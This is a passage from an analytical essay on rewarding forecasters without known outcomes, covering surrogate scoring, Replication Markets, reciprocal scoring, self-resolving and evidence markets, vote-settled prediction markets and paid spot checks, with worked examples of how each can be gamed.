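To make a label, the organiser picks another forecaster at random and tosses a weighted coin, so that a forecast of 0.8 becomes "true" 80% of the time. The error rates come from how often such labels agree. Suppose the organiser makes labels from three different forecasters on each question, and a share t of all events is true. If the forecasters' errors are independent, the chances that one, two or three labels all say "true" are

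A1 = t(1 − e1) + (1 − t)e0
A2 = t(1 − e1)² + (1 − t)e0²
A3 = t(1 − e1)³ + (1 − t)e0³.

The organiser can observe A1, A2 and A3, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. With the error rates above and t = 0.6, the organiser would find A1 = 0.50, A2 = 0.31 and A3 = 0.209. The quantities 1 − e1 and e0 then satisfy

sum = (A3 − A1A2) / (A2 − A1²) = 0.9
product = (A1A3 − A2²) / (A2 − A1²) = 0.14,

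so they must be 0.7 and 0.2. Liu and colleagues proved that agreement among four or more labels adds nothing further.

The equations have two solutions, one in which 60% of events are true and the labels are mostly right, and one in which 40% are true and the labels are mostly wrong. To choose between them, the organiser has to know whether more than half of the events are true. A wrong choice scores true events as false and false events as true, on average, so a report of 0.7 on a true event gets an average of −0.49.

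Liu and colleagues say this fact is usually easy to find out, and give the replication of published studies as an example. But it was not easy in the largest project to use their method. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 55% of the claims but only 49% of the papers replicated. An organiser could instead assume that forecasters are right more often than wrong, but then a crowd that reversed all its answers would score as well as an honest one.

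### Similar questions and independent mistakes

Liu and colleagues proved that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy whatever the others do, if each person uses the same strategy on every question. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. For instance, if the other forecasters shade all their answers towards 0.5, the estimated error rates rise and the correction adjusts for this. The proof assumes unlimited questions and forecasters, but the result still holds for large finite numbers if people can report only in fixed steps, such as whole percentages.

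If everyone else gives uninformative answers, the method gives a forecaster a score of zero. This discourages forecasters from agreeing on uninformative answers only if honest forecasters score above zero, as they do when the underlying score is 1 minus the Brier score. If the underlying score is the negative of the Brier score, a perfect forecaster would score zero, so honest forecasters can't score higher than that.

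The questions also need to have similar error rates, because the organiser estimates one pair of rates for all of them. Suppose that 60% of events are true and that half the questions are easy, with both error rates at 0.1, while the other half are hard, with both at 0.4. The equations then give e0 = 0.22 and e1 = 0.20 for every question. Someone who can tell easy questions from hard ones, and who believes an event has probability 0.7, does best by reporting 0.75 if the question is easy and 0.55 if it is hard.

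Shared mistakes do more damage, because the method assumes that forecasters' information is related only through the truth. Suppose they all judge a study by whether its result sounds plausible, answering 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and that 60% of results sound plausible. All labels for a study then agree, so A1, A2 and A3 all equal 0.6, and the equations give error rates of zero. If only 70% of plausible results replicate, a forecaster who correctly says 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 for each plausible result, while those who say 1 get none. Liu and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee honest forecasts without the truth if people can use side information to coordinate.

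### Tests on past forecasts

Liu and colleagues tried the method on 14 sets of forecasts whose outcomes they knew. Four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran. The other seven came from MIT studies with questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. Liu and colleagues compared each forecaster's surrogate score with the score based on real outcomes.

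Surrogate scores and real Brier scores had a correlation above 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets, more than for any of the four other peer prediction methods that Liu and colleagues tested. But a forecaster whose real Brier score was worse by 0.1 had a surrogate score that was worse by only about 0.074. Shared mistakes could explain this, because an error that the reference answer repeats barely worsens a forecaster's surrogate score. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying surrogate scores by about 1.25, which would not affect incentives but also would not help a forecaster who had avoided the shared mistake.

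The method was less reliable at finding the very best forecasters. Of those in the top tenth by surrogate score, 40% were also in the top tenth by real Brier score, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Some of this mismatch comes from luck in the real outcomes.

Most of these data sets had at least 20 forecasts per question. When Liu and colleagues kept only four or five, the correlations fell, and the simpler method of scoring people against an adjusted crowd average more often reached correlations above 0.8. No forecaster had earned money or rank from a surrogate score, so the tests show how well such scores measure accuracy when nobody is trying to game them.

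### Replication Markets

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA launched SCORE, a programme to estimate the reliability of about 3,000 claims from social and behavioural science papers. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) expected other teams to retest about 5% of the claims. Replication Markets, one of two SCORE projects that collected human forecasts, covered about 300 claims a month. Participants first answered surveys about how likely each claim was to replicate, then traded on the same claims in a two-week market.

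The market could pay out only on retested claims, and only after the results arrived. Surrogate scoring let the team pay survey participants every month. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) advertised more than $100,000 in payouts across the project. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, reported that participation rose after the monthly prizes began, though prompt payment could have had this effect under any scoring rule.

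The payments differed from those in the proof. Under the project's plan, included in *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), the team divided the survey into batches of ten claims and paid the top four forecasters in each batch $80, $40, $20 and $20. As in other contests that reward rank, honest forecasts were not necessarily the best way to win. The team also based payments on a version of the score that depends only on how a forecaster orders the claims. A forecaster who halved every probability would have earned the same amount, so forecasters had no financial reason to get the overall level of their probabilities right.

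The plan also averaged each forecaster's score over the possible labels instead of drawing one. With the Brier score, this amounts to scoring forecasts against

(m − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1),

where m is the crowd's average forecast. With the error rates used earlier, a crowd average of 0.65 counts as 0.9. The correction moves the crowd's forecasts further apart but leaves them in the same order. Under the version used for payments, somebody who knew the crowd's averages would therefore do best by copying their order.

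Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, conceded in an online comment that the survey was "potentially a Keynesian beauty contest". John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Twardy thought that beating the method would take a lot of coordination, and that "the truth is probably a good bet". His view is reasonable if forecasters answer separately and their answers have little in common except the truth, but the survey showed everyone the same summary and key statistics for each claim, and many participants would have known the same famous replication failures.

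In the eighth round, the team discovered a coordinated attack that made up about a third of the surveys. According to Twardy, it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though fewer than the team had feared.

For example, suppose 60% of claims are true and honest labels have the earlier error rates of 0.3 and 0.2. A third of participants ignore the claims and use a shared secret list of a random half of them, answering "true" for claims on the list and "false" for the rest. The real error rates are now e1 = 0.37 and e0 = 0.30, but the three equations give 0.28 and 0.25 because they treat agreement within the group as evidence of accuracy. Under the Brier version, a group member who knows nothing about the claims would score best by reporting 0.89 for claims on the list and 0.18 for the rest, although the true probability is 0.6 for both.

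Liu, Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that the team could not check during the project whether the rule had found the best forecasters. They saw it as a positive sign that forecasts built with surrogate scores correlated strongly with market prices. But many people took part in both the survey and the market, so the forecasts and prices could reflect the same mistakes.

A preliminary survey shows why a high correlation can mislead. Before the first round, 226 people forecast replication rates for SCORE as a whole, for six groups of fields and for five periods. Gordon and colleagues combined the answers in several ways:

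| Method | Forecast for SCORE as a whole | Correlation with market prices over the 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 49% | 0.957 |
| Top scorers, order-based surrogate score | 49% | 0.935 |
| Top scorers, Brier-based surrogate score | 31% | 0.963 |

The Brier version had the highest correlation with the market, but its forecast was far below both the market's 47% and the eventual result. Correlation doesn't measure a constant gap like this. The order-based version did no better than averaging everyone's answers. The survey was a harsh test because it had only 12 overlapping questions, which asked for rates instead of yes-or-no outcomes.

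### How well people predicted the replications

The pandemic delayed the replications, and SCORE published its main results in April 2026. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared the human forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. The other human forecasting project, repliCATS, used structured group discussion.

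| Project | Median share of outcomes predicted correctly | Range | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 73% | 68–76% | 0.76 |
| repliCATS | 68% | 59–78% | 0.76 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) quotes success rates of 76% and 78%, which are the best results for the two projects, not the medians. The gap between 73% and 68% is about two studies out of 37. With only 37 studies, a measured accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 85%.

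People can evidently predict replications better than chance, but p-values alone may do about as well. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In Gordon's analysis of 103 findings from earlier projects, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%. About 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Predicting that only findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less would replicate would therefore also have been right about 73% of the time. Replication Markets set its opening prices using a rule based on p-values, which Twardy described as 70% accurate, so some of the accuracy of its final prices was already present before anyone traded.

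These results do not test surrogate scoring itself. Replication Markets combined surveys with markets and had no comparison group that answered the same survey for a flat fee. repliCATS achieved the same AUC through group discussion, so the scoring rule may not have been necessary. The Replication Markets plan included a direct check of whether people with better surrogate scores also had better Brier scores once the replications were done. Gordon could not run this check in 2021 because there were no outcomes yet. Even a strong correlation would show only that the score measured accuracy, not that paying people by it had made them more honest or careful.

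### Machine forecasts

SCORE also funded three AI systems that could have assessed claims far more cheaply than people. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems' scores modestly matched the distribution of human judgements but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The developers had designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, which were a proxy for replication.

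Later systems did better when their developers could train them on real replication results. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition in which teams submitted a probability for each claim. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the top fifth of claims, by forecast | Replication rate of the bottom fifth |
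|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | About 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

These figures somewhat overstate the teams' performance, because they use each team's best model in each round, chosen after the results were known. The third round was also small, and its claims came from research on health behaviour, while the earlier ones came from SCORE. The models still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but their probabilities were often too high. One likely reason is that teams had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in the first two rounds, but only 46% of the new claims replicated.

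## Scoring forecasters against better-informed forecasters

Surrogate scoring takes its reference answers from whoever takes part. An organiser can instead choose people whose answers are likely to be good. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The organiser can pay as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100.

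Because the method doesn't need an outcome, the organiser can also ask about cause and effect directly, such as how many people would die if the government imposed a mask mandate today and everything else stayed the same.

### Stopping forecasters from agreeing on a lazy answer

The danger is that forecasters settle on an uninformative equilibrium. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if their estimates of future pandemic deaths match. They can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and agreement on any of these answers is an equilibrium.

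Suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that somebody in the group does. Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too. They will if the prize is worth the effort and they expect careful forecasters to reach the same number. The result holds for a group of any size, because one careful forecaster is enough to stop the others from winning by agreeing on a low-effort forecast.

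However, this argument relies on a prize that requires everyone to match. Karger and colleagues recommend a version that uses the other team's median, which one careful person barely affects. If eleven of the twelve people on the other team answer 0, the median is 0 whatever Anna does. The organiser therefore needs most of each team to be careful, which makes recruitment much more important than it is in the example.

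Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scoring is not "knave-proof", and list four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest effort.

| What a forecaster might do | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Adjust for a bias they expect in the other team | Recruit people with a record of unbiased forecasts |
| Ignore information the other team probably lacks | Use large teams whose members share what they find |
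| Do little work | Recruit people who value their reputation, require visible contributions, and have outside judges rate explanations |
| Agree on answers with a friend on the other team | Hide who is on which team, monitor people's reasoning, or add more teams |

They use an article in an uncommon language to illustrate the information problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Someone who has read the article should then expect the other team to know about it.

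The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The chance that everyone misses the article is 28% for a team of 12, and 61% for a team of 50 whose members each have a 1% chance of finding it. The members' chances are also probably not independent, since a team in which nobody reads the language will probably miss the article however large it is. Whoever finds the article must still persuade enough teammates to move the median.

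### How a public estimate can crowd out private research

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. Each forecaster chooses how much effort to make and then gets a private estimate, θᵢ, of the true value, θ. More effort makes the estimate more precise. The forecaster reports f and receives

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort,

where f̄ is the average report, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the strength of the prize for matching others. The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say:

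f = (α E[θ | θᵢ] + π E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π).

The model assumes that every value of θ is equally likely before anyone does research. A forecaster's private estimate is then their best guess of the truth. It is also their best guess of the average report, if everyone else reports their own estimate. The forecaster therefore reports their private estimate, and a larger prize produces more effort without distorting the answer.

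Real questions usually come with some public information, which changes this result. Suppose everyone has seen a projection of 200,000 deaths. One forecaster's research points to 300,000, and the two are equally reliable, so the forecaster believes the answer is 250,000. But the others will also lean towards the projection, and they expect everyone else to do the same.

Let w be the fraction of the distance from the projection to their own estimate that an honest forecaster would move, here 1/2. In equilibrium, forecasters move only

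wα / (α + π(1 − w))

of the distance. If they care equally about the truth and the prize, this forecaster reports about 233,000. If the prize matters nine times as much, they report about 209,000. As the prize comes to dominate, the report approaches 200,000, and the research has almost no effect on it. This is the weakness of output agreement, which can elicit only common knowledge. Recruiting people who care about accuracy helps because it raises α.

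### A survey of 1,284 people

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, people gave a central forecast and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty.

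After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. The organisers offered $100 to the five most accurate people in one group, and to the five people in another group whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes. In the table, lower errors are better, and zero is the control group's mean.

| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time taken |
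|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

In the study, the reciprocal and Brier scoring groups did not differ significantly on central forecasts, and both beat the control group. Across all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

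The five-percentile measure rewards forecasters for understating their uncertainty, which may explain part of the Brier group's advantage. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the same number five times, however uncertain they are. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

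The survey shows that people will try to be accurate when told to match an accurate panel. It's a much weaker test of collusion, because participants were strangers who answered once, couldn't contact each other, and saw no results that would help them learn which answers paid. In the Halloween experiment, by contrast, players found profitable agreements after many rounds with the same partners.

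Participants also had nobody to collude with, because their scores depended on the superforecasters and not on each other. The 17 superforecasters who took the survey were competing for the best Brier scores, which gave them a reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, the reference group would have no such reason. The instructions also told people that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win, so the survey doesn't show what strategy they would have worked out for themselves.

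### Two teams forecast COVID-19 policies

A second study, in the summer of 2020, was closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19. They gave a baseline forecast, then forecast deaths if each of eleven policies, and two combinations of them, were imposed immediately nationwide. Their bonuses depended on the other team's median forecasts.

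The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives that year, over 40,000. They expected almost no benefit from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

The teams could have reached some of this agreement without any insight into the pandemic. A combination of policies should save at least as many lives as any one of them alone, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people should save at least as many as a ban on gatherings of more than 50. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of the ban on larger gatherings. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Those findings are only loosely comparable with the ranking because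 the teams had considered a stricter order than most American states adopted.

The baseline forecasts are a better check because their outcomes are known. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams agreed with each other, so comparing their forecasts would not have revealed these errors. The estimated effects of the policies could still be roughly right, because an error in the baseline may cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from another.

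In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at about 15%. The most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was wrong. The platform displayed their team's median, so they could copy it without doing any research. Most of the forecasters said they had always been honest, but they were a carefully chosen group working on an urgent problem for two weeks. People who used the method for years might become more strategic.

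### Predicting other people's views of existential risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed that forecasters answering any long-range question also predict how others would answer it. Forecasters would get feedback within days instead of decades. The paper called the resulting scores "imperfect proxies" and said the scores should gain credibility by proving useful, for example by predicting real outcomes.

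The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held later that year, offered a chance to test this because participants also predicted each other's forecasts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers were exploring bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others accurately, and were testing whether these skills were early signs of reliable long-range forecasting.

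The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. It does not report whether people who predicted others' forecasts well were also more accurate. That was the condition for trusting the measure, so the published summary does not show that the measure can be trusted.

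Scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts could favour one side of a dispute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were especially worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, so they would score lower. They may have poor judgement in general, or they may understand AI well but misjudge how many people agree with them. The score can't distinguish between these explanations.

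The resolved questions about AI show why this matters. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
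| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose a participant had given the Olympiad result a 50% chance. Scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%, that forecast would have received a penalty of 0.23, while a copy of the superforecasters' forecast would have received none. Scored against the outcome, the penalties would have been 0.25 and 0.95, respectively. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded the less accurate forecast. Dividing the superforecasters into two teams would not have helped, because both teams would probably have made the same mistake.

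Progress on different AI tests tends to go together, so these four results are closer to one surprise than to four. They also don't show that experts are always the better panel to match. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. An organiser in 2022 could not have known which panel to trust on which subject.

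The median of many forecasts was still a better reference than one person's answer, by about one standard deviation of accuracy. Averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones. Shared errors are likely to be largest when the world departs from recent experience, which is often why people want a long-range forecast.

### Markets that settle themselves

A later forecaster can be better informed than an earlier one without being more skilled, because they can see what everyone before them has said. Srinivasan and colleagues used this fact to design a self-resolving prediction market, which never observes the outcome. It works as follows:

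1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final trader's.

If the previous forecast was q₀, the trader reports q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

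r log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

A trader's score is the improvement in cross-entropy over the previous forecast. Cross-entropy here is the average logarithmic score a forecast would get if the event happened with probability r, the final forecast. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6. With natural logarithms, they gain 0.10 if the final forecast is 0.8 and lose 0.02 if it is 0.5. A trader who repeats the previous forecast always scores zero, so copying is rewarded less than under a score based on distance from a market price.

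As with other stand-ins, a trader's best report is the value they expect the reference to take. If later traders believe an honest report and add their own information, that value is the trader's own probability, for the same reason as in recursive forecasting, so honest reporting seems optimal in this case.

But a trader can also influence the final forecast. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 0.5, and the first trader's private information will justify either 0.49 or 0.99. Suppose it justifies 0.49. An honest report earns almost nothing because it barely moves the forecast. If the trader falsely reports 0.99 and the next trader, who knows very little, believes it, the market may close with a final forecast of about 0.99. The first trader then earns about 0.64.

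The gap of k traders is meant to prevent this. Each later trader brings independent information, which gradually outweighs the lie. Suppose each one has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. A trader who lies still gains about 0.16 on average if the final forecast draws on three of these signals, but loses about 0.16 if it draws on four.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium when k, the number of later traders, is large enough. If the organiser doesn't know how finely traders' information varies, they can still choose k so that no one gains more than a small amount by lying. The required k grows slowly as that amount shrinks, but rises steeply when traders know little. To guarantee that a trader can't move the final forecast they expect more than one percentage point from their own belief, the general formula requires 21 later traders if signals are right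 80% of the time, and 149 if they are right 60% of the time. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer would often be enough.

The drawback of a large k is that each trader is less likely to be scored. If the organiser wants to score 100 traders on average, each trader has an 84% chance of being scored when k is 21, but only a 55% chance when k is 149. Traders who aren't scored get the flat fee whatever they forecast. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, so even the final trader has a reason to forecast well.

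The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have information that is related only through the truth. If they all read the same misleading article, later traders repeat the mistake instead of correcting it. The model also assumes that traders already have their information. They could all ignore the question and repeat one number, and nearly all of them would earn zero. Honest traders earn more on average, but if research costs more than the extra payment, traders may prefer to repeat the number.

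### What manipulators could do

If someone pushes a price from 0.3 to 0.9 in an ordinary market, other traders can bet against the new price and expect to profit when the outcome is known. They can't expect that profit in a market that settles on its own price, because the manipulated price may become the official answer.

Closing the market at a random time limits this danger. If 10 of 100 traders are manipulators and they arrive in random order, there is a 10% chance that one of them sets the final forecast. A manipulator can't save their money for the last moment because nobody knows when the market will close. Defenders of the design can add that people also try to inflate prices and sell in ordinary markets, and that holding a price far from what most people believe is expensive.

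But the 10% figure assumes that the other 90 traders stay honest, and they may not if they know about the manipulators. Suppose 10% of traders always report 0.9, another 10% always report their honest belief of 0.3, and the remaining 80% report whatever final forecast they expect. If x is what these strategic traders report, then

x = 0.8x + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9,

so x = 0.6. The manipulators are only a tenth of the market, yet they move most of it halfway to their preferred answer. What matters is how many there are compared with the people who would be honest regardless of payment. If there are no such honest people, the strategic traders all end up at 0.9.

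Some chance of settling the market on the real outcome would help, because it gives traders a reason to resist manipulation. Side payments would make the problem worse, because a rich manipulator could pay later traders to confirm a false forecast. The proof does not cover payments made outside the market.

### An experiment with six traders

Srinivasan and colleagues reported no experiment, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) had already tested a simpler design, a market that settles on its closing price, in *Self-Resolving Information Markets*. Their "face value" hypothesis was that people would treat this market like an ordinary one, because the market's question is the one thing every trader can see and use to guess what others will do.

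Six people took part in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers filled a virtual urn with black and white balls and randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Everyone bet on the chance of drawing a black ball and was told the result of a random draw once a minute. The ordinary market paid according to the real share of black balls, and the self-resolving market paid according to its own closing price. Both closed at an unannounced time after the fifth draw.

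The closing prices of paired markets differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The self-resolving markets had a lower average squared error, 0.012 compared with 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Nearly all of that advantage came from the ninth round, in which the true share was 28%, the self-resolving market closed at 24%, and the ordinary one closed at 72%. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds. The two therefore seem to have performed about equally well in this very small test.

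The instructions may have helped, because they told people in the self-resolving markets that the price represented the market's judgement of the probability, in light of the draws. Only four of the six could clearly explain afterwards how the payments differed, so the others may have thought they were betting on the urn in both markets. A later experiment, described by Ahlstrom-Vij in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, also found practically equal accuracy, and that price movements were more strongly correlated between matched markets than between randomly paired ones.

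Honesty was easy in the urn experiment because traders received their information for free, had no interest in a particular answer, and had little to coordinate on except the draws. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggested that manipulation was the most important thing to test next, since even a slight sign of it might end the convention of answering the question as asked.

### Settling a market on evidence

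Later traders can't tell from a forecast alone why someone made it. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence, a forecast or both, and in which the evidence can decide the result. In its main example, the market is about which of several AI models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers the question correctly.

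Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the market calculates the share that each model answered correctly. It then draws the winner at random, giving models with higher shares a better chance. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares for two models, the first wins with probability

e^(θ₁/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ)),

where τ, the "temperature", controls how random the draw is.

Randomness reduces the reward for hiding evidence. Suppose one model answers 70% of the questions correctly and the other 60%. At a temperature of 1, the better model wins 52.5% of the time, and increasing its lead by one percentage point raises that chance by only about 0.25 points. At a temperature of 0.1, it wins 73% of the time, but the same increase raises its chance by about 2 points. An organiser who wants the result to reflect the evidence must therefore accept a stronger incentive to hide some of it.

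Hossain and colleagues proved that a trader in their market can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting beliefs. The market pays more for evidence when the answer is more uncertain, and the organiser can lose only up to a fixed amount. An AI model would check submissions, and traders could stake money to dispute its decisions.

The proposal has an advantage over a self-resolving market because it replaces an opinion about the answer with material anyone can inspect. But the proof concerns traders who already have some evidence and decide how much of it to submit. A company that wants its model to win could search for questions that suit the model and submit them all. The collection would be biased even if each question were correct and relevant. A checker that judges questions individually would miss this, so the organiser would need some independent idea of what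 a fair set looks like.

### Settling a market by vote

Some large markets already rely on other people's judgement to settle disputed bets. Polymarket uses a system run by UMA, a cryptocurrency project. Someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit, and others can challenge the result. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those who commit more tokens get more votes. Voters on the losing side lose a small part of their tokens to the winners.

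Voters usually know more than the traders did, because they vote after the event and can read the news. But the vote pays them for agreeing with the majority. A voter who thinks the right answer is "no" but expects most votes to go to "yes" does better by voting "yes". Voters may also have bet on the outcome themselves. Suppose a voter has committed $5 million of tokens and would lose 0.1% of them by voting with the minority. That penalty is $5,000, much less than the voter would lose if a $50,000 bet failed. The main protection is that tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes, and the largest holders would lose the most.

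A dispute in March 2025 tested that protection. A Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April drew about $7 million in trades. Token holders settled it as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports, one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds. The vote doesn't prove bad faith, because officials had announced in February that they had agreed on terms, and the contract's wording was open to interpretation.

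Settling a contract by a fixed source of truth can avoid a vote, but people can manipulate the source instead. *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that was due to settle by a particular online map. Someone allegedly edited the map to change the result.

Doubts about settlement also affect prices before any dispute begins. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen, there is a 10% chance that voters will wrongly declare that it did. A contract that pays $1 for "yes" is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = $0.28. Scoring forecasters against that price partly rewards them for predicting the voters' mistakes.

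## Spot checks, hidden criteria and weaker incentives

When token holders vote on a disputed contract, their votes are a substitute for the truth. Organisers can often check the truth directly for a small part of the work, for instance by rerunning one experiment in twenty. If they pay people according to the results of those checks, and nobody knows in advance which items will be checked, gaming becomes risky on every item. Organisers who can't check any of the work can still make gaming less rewarding by hiding their criteria or making rewards depend less on them.

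### Paying for a random sample

Suppose full checking would earn a rater s dollars on an item. The organiser instead checks the item with probability a, pays s/a if the check takes place, and pays nothing otherwise. The expected payment is

a × (s/a) + (1 − a) × 0 = s.

The same holds for every report the rater could make, so the report with the highest expected payment under full checking also has the highest expected payment under spot checks. If the scoring rule is proper, the rater still does best by being honest.

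But the payments become riskier. Their variance is

E[s²]/a − (E[s])²,

which grows roughly in proportion to 1/a when a is small. The table shows the effect on someone who rates 100 papers as good or bad and is right 80% of the time, if full checking pays $1 for each correct rating.

| Share of papers checked | Payment for a correct rating on a checked paper | Average total | Standard deviation of total |
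|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $80 | $4 |
| 10% | $10 | $80 | $27 |
| 1% | $100 | $80 | $89 |

When the organiser checks 1% of papers, this careful rater has about a 45% chance of earning nothing.

Risk-averse people value such payments at less than the average payout. Suppose a rater judges a single paper, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their pay. A one-in-ten chance of $10 is then worth about a third as much to them as a certain $1. To restore the original incentive, the organiser would have to offer $100 for a correct rating on a checked paper, which raises the expected cost of a correct rating from $1 to $10. The problem is smaller for someone who rates hundreds of papers, because the luck partly evens out.

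A fixed fee can reduce the risk. In the example with 10% checking, the organiser could pay 80 cents for every paper, add $2 for each correct rating on a checked paper, and deduct $8 for each wrong one. The average total is still $80 and the reward for accuracy is the same, but the standard deviation falls from $27 to about $13. However, few volunteers would agree to the deductions.

Checkers also make mistakes. If a checker is right 90% of the time and the errors are random, the careful rater agrees with the checker 74% of the time, and someone who tosses a coin 50%. The careful rater's advantage falls from 30 percentage points to 24, so the organiser has to raise the payment by a quarter to keep the incentive the same. A biased checker is worse, because raters then do best by predicting the bias, as forecasters could in the Van Nostrand experiment. If the checker prefers long papers, larger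 payments only strengthen raters' incentive to reward length.

### When raters can all see something cheap

An organiser could score people against the truth on checked items and against each other's reports on the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) showed that this can need more checks than using spot checks alone, even though it uses more information.

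Most peer prediction theory assumes that each rater learns only one thing about an item. In Gao and colleagues' model, raters can either work to form a considered opinion or glance at an irrelevant feature that everyone sees the same way. The main setting is students grading each other's essays, where the feature might be length, formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes.

In the earlier example, good and bad papers are equally common and a careful impression is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that half the papers are long, that length is unrelated to quality, and that reading a paper takes $6 worth of time. The organiser pays $100 per point under the rule that subtracts agreement on different papers from agreement on the same paper. On checked papers, the organiser applies the same rule to the rater's answers and those of a trusted expert who is always right.

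| Average payment per paper | Both raters read | Both raters judge by length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, scored against each other | $18 | $50 |
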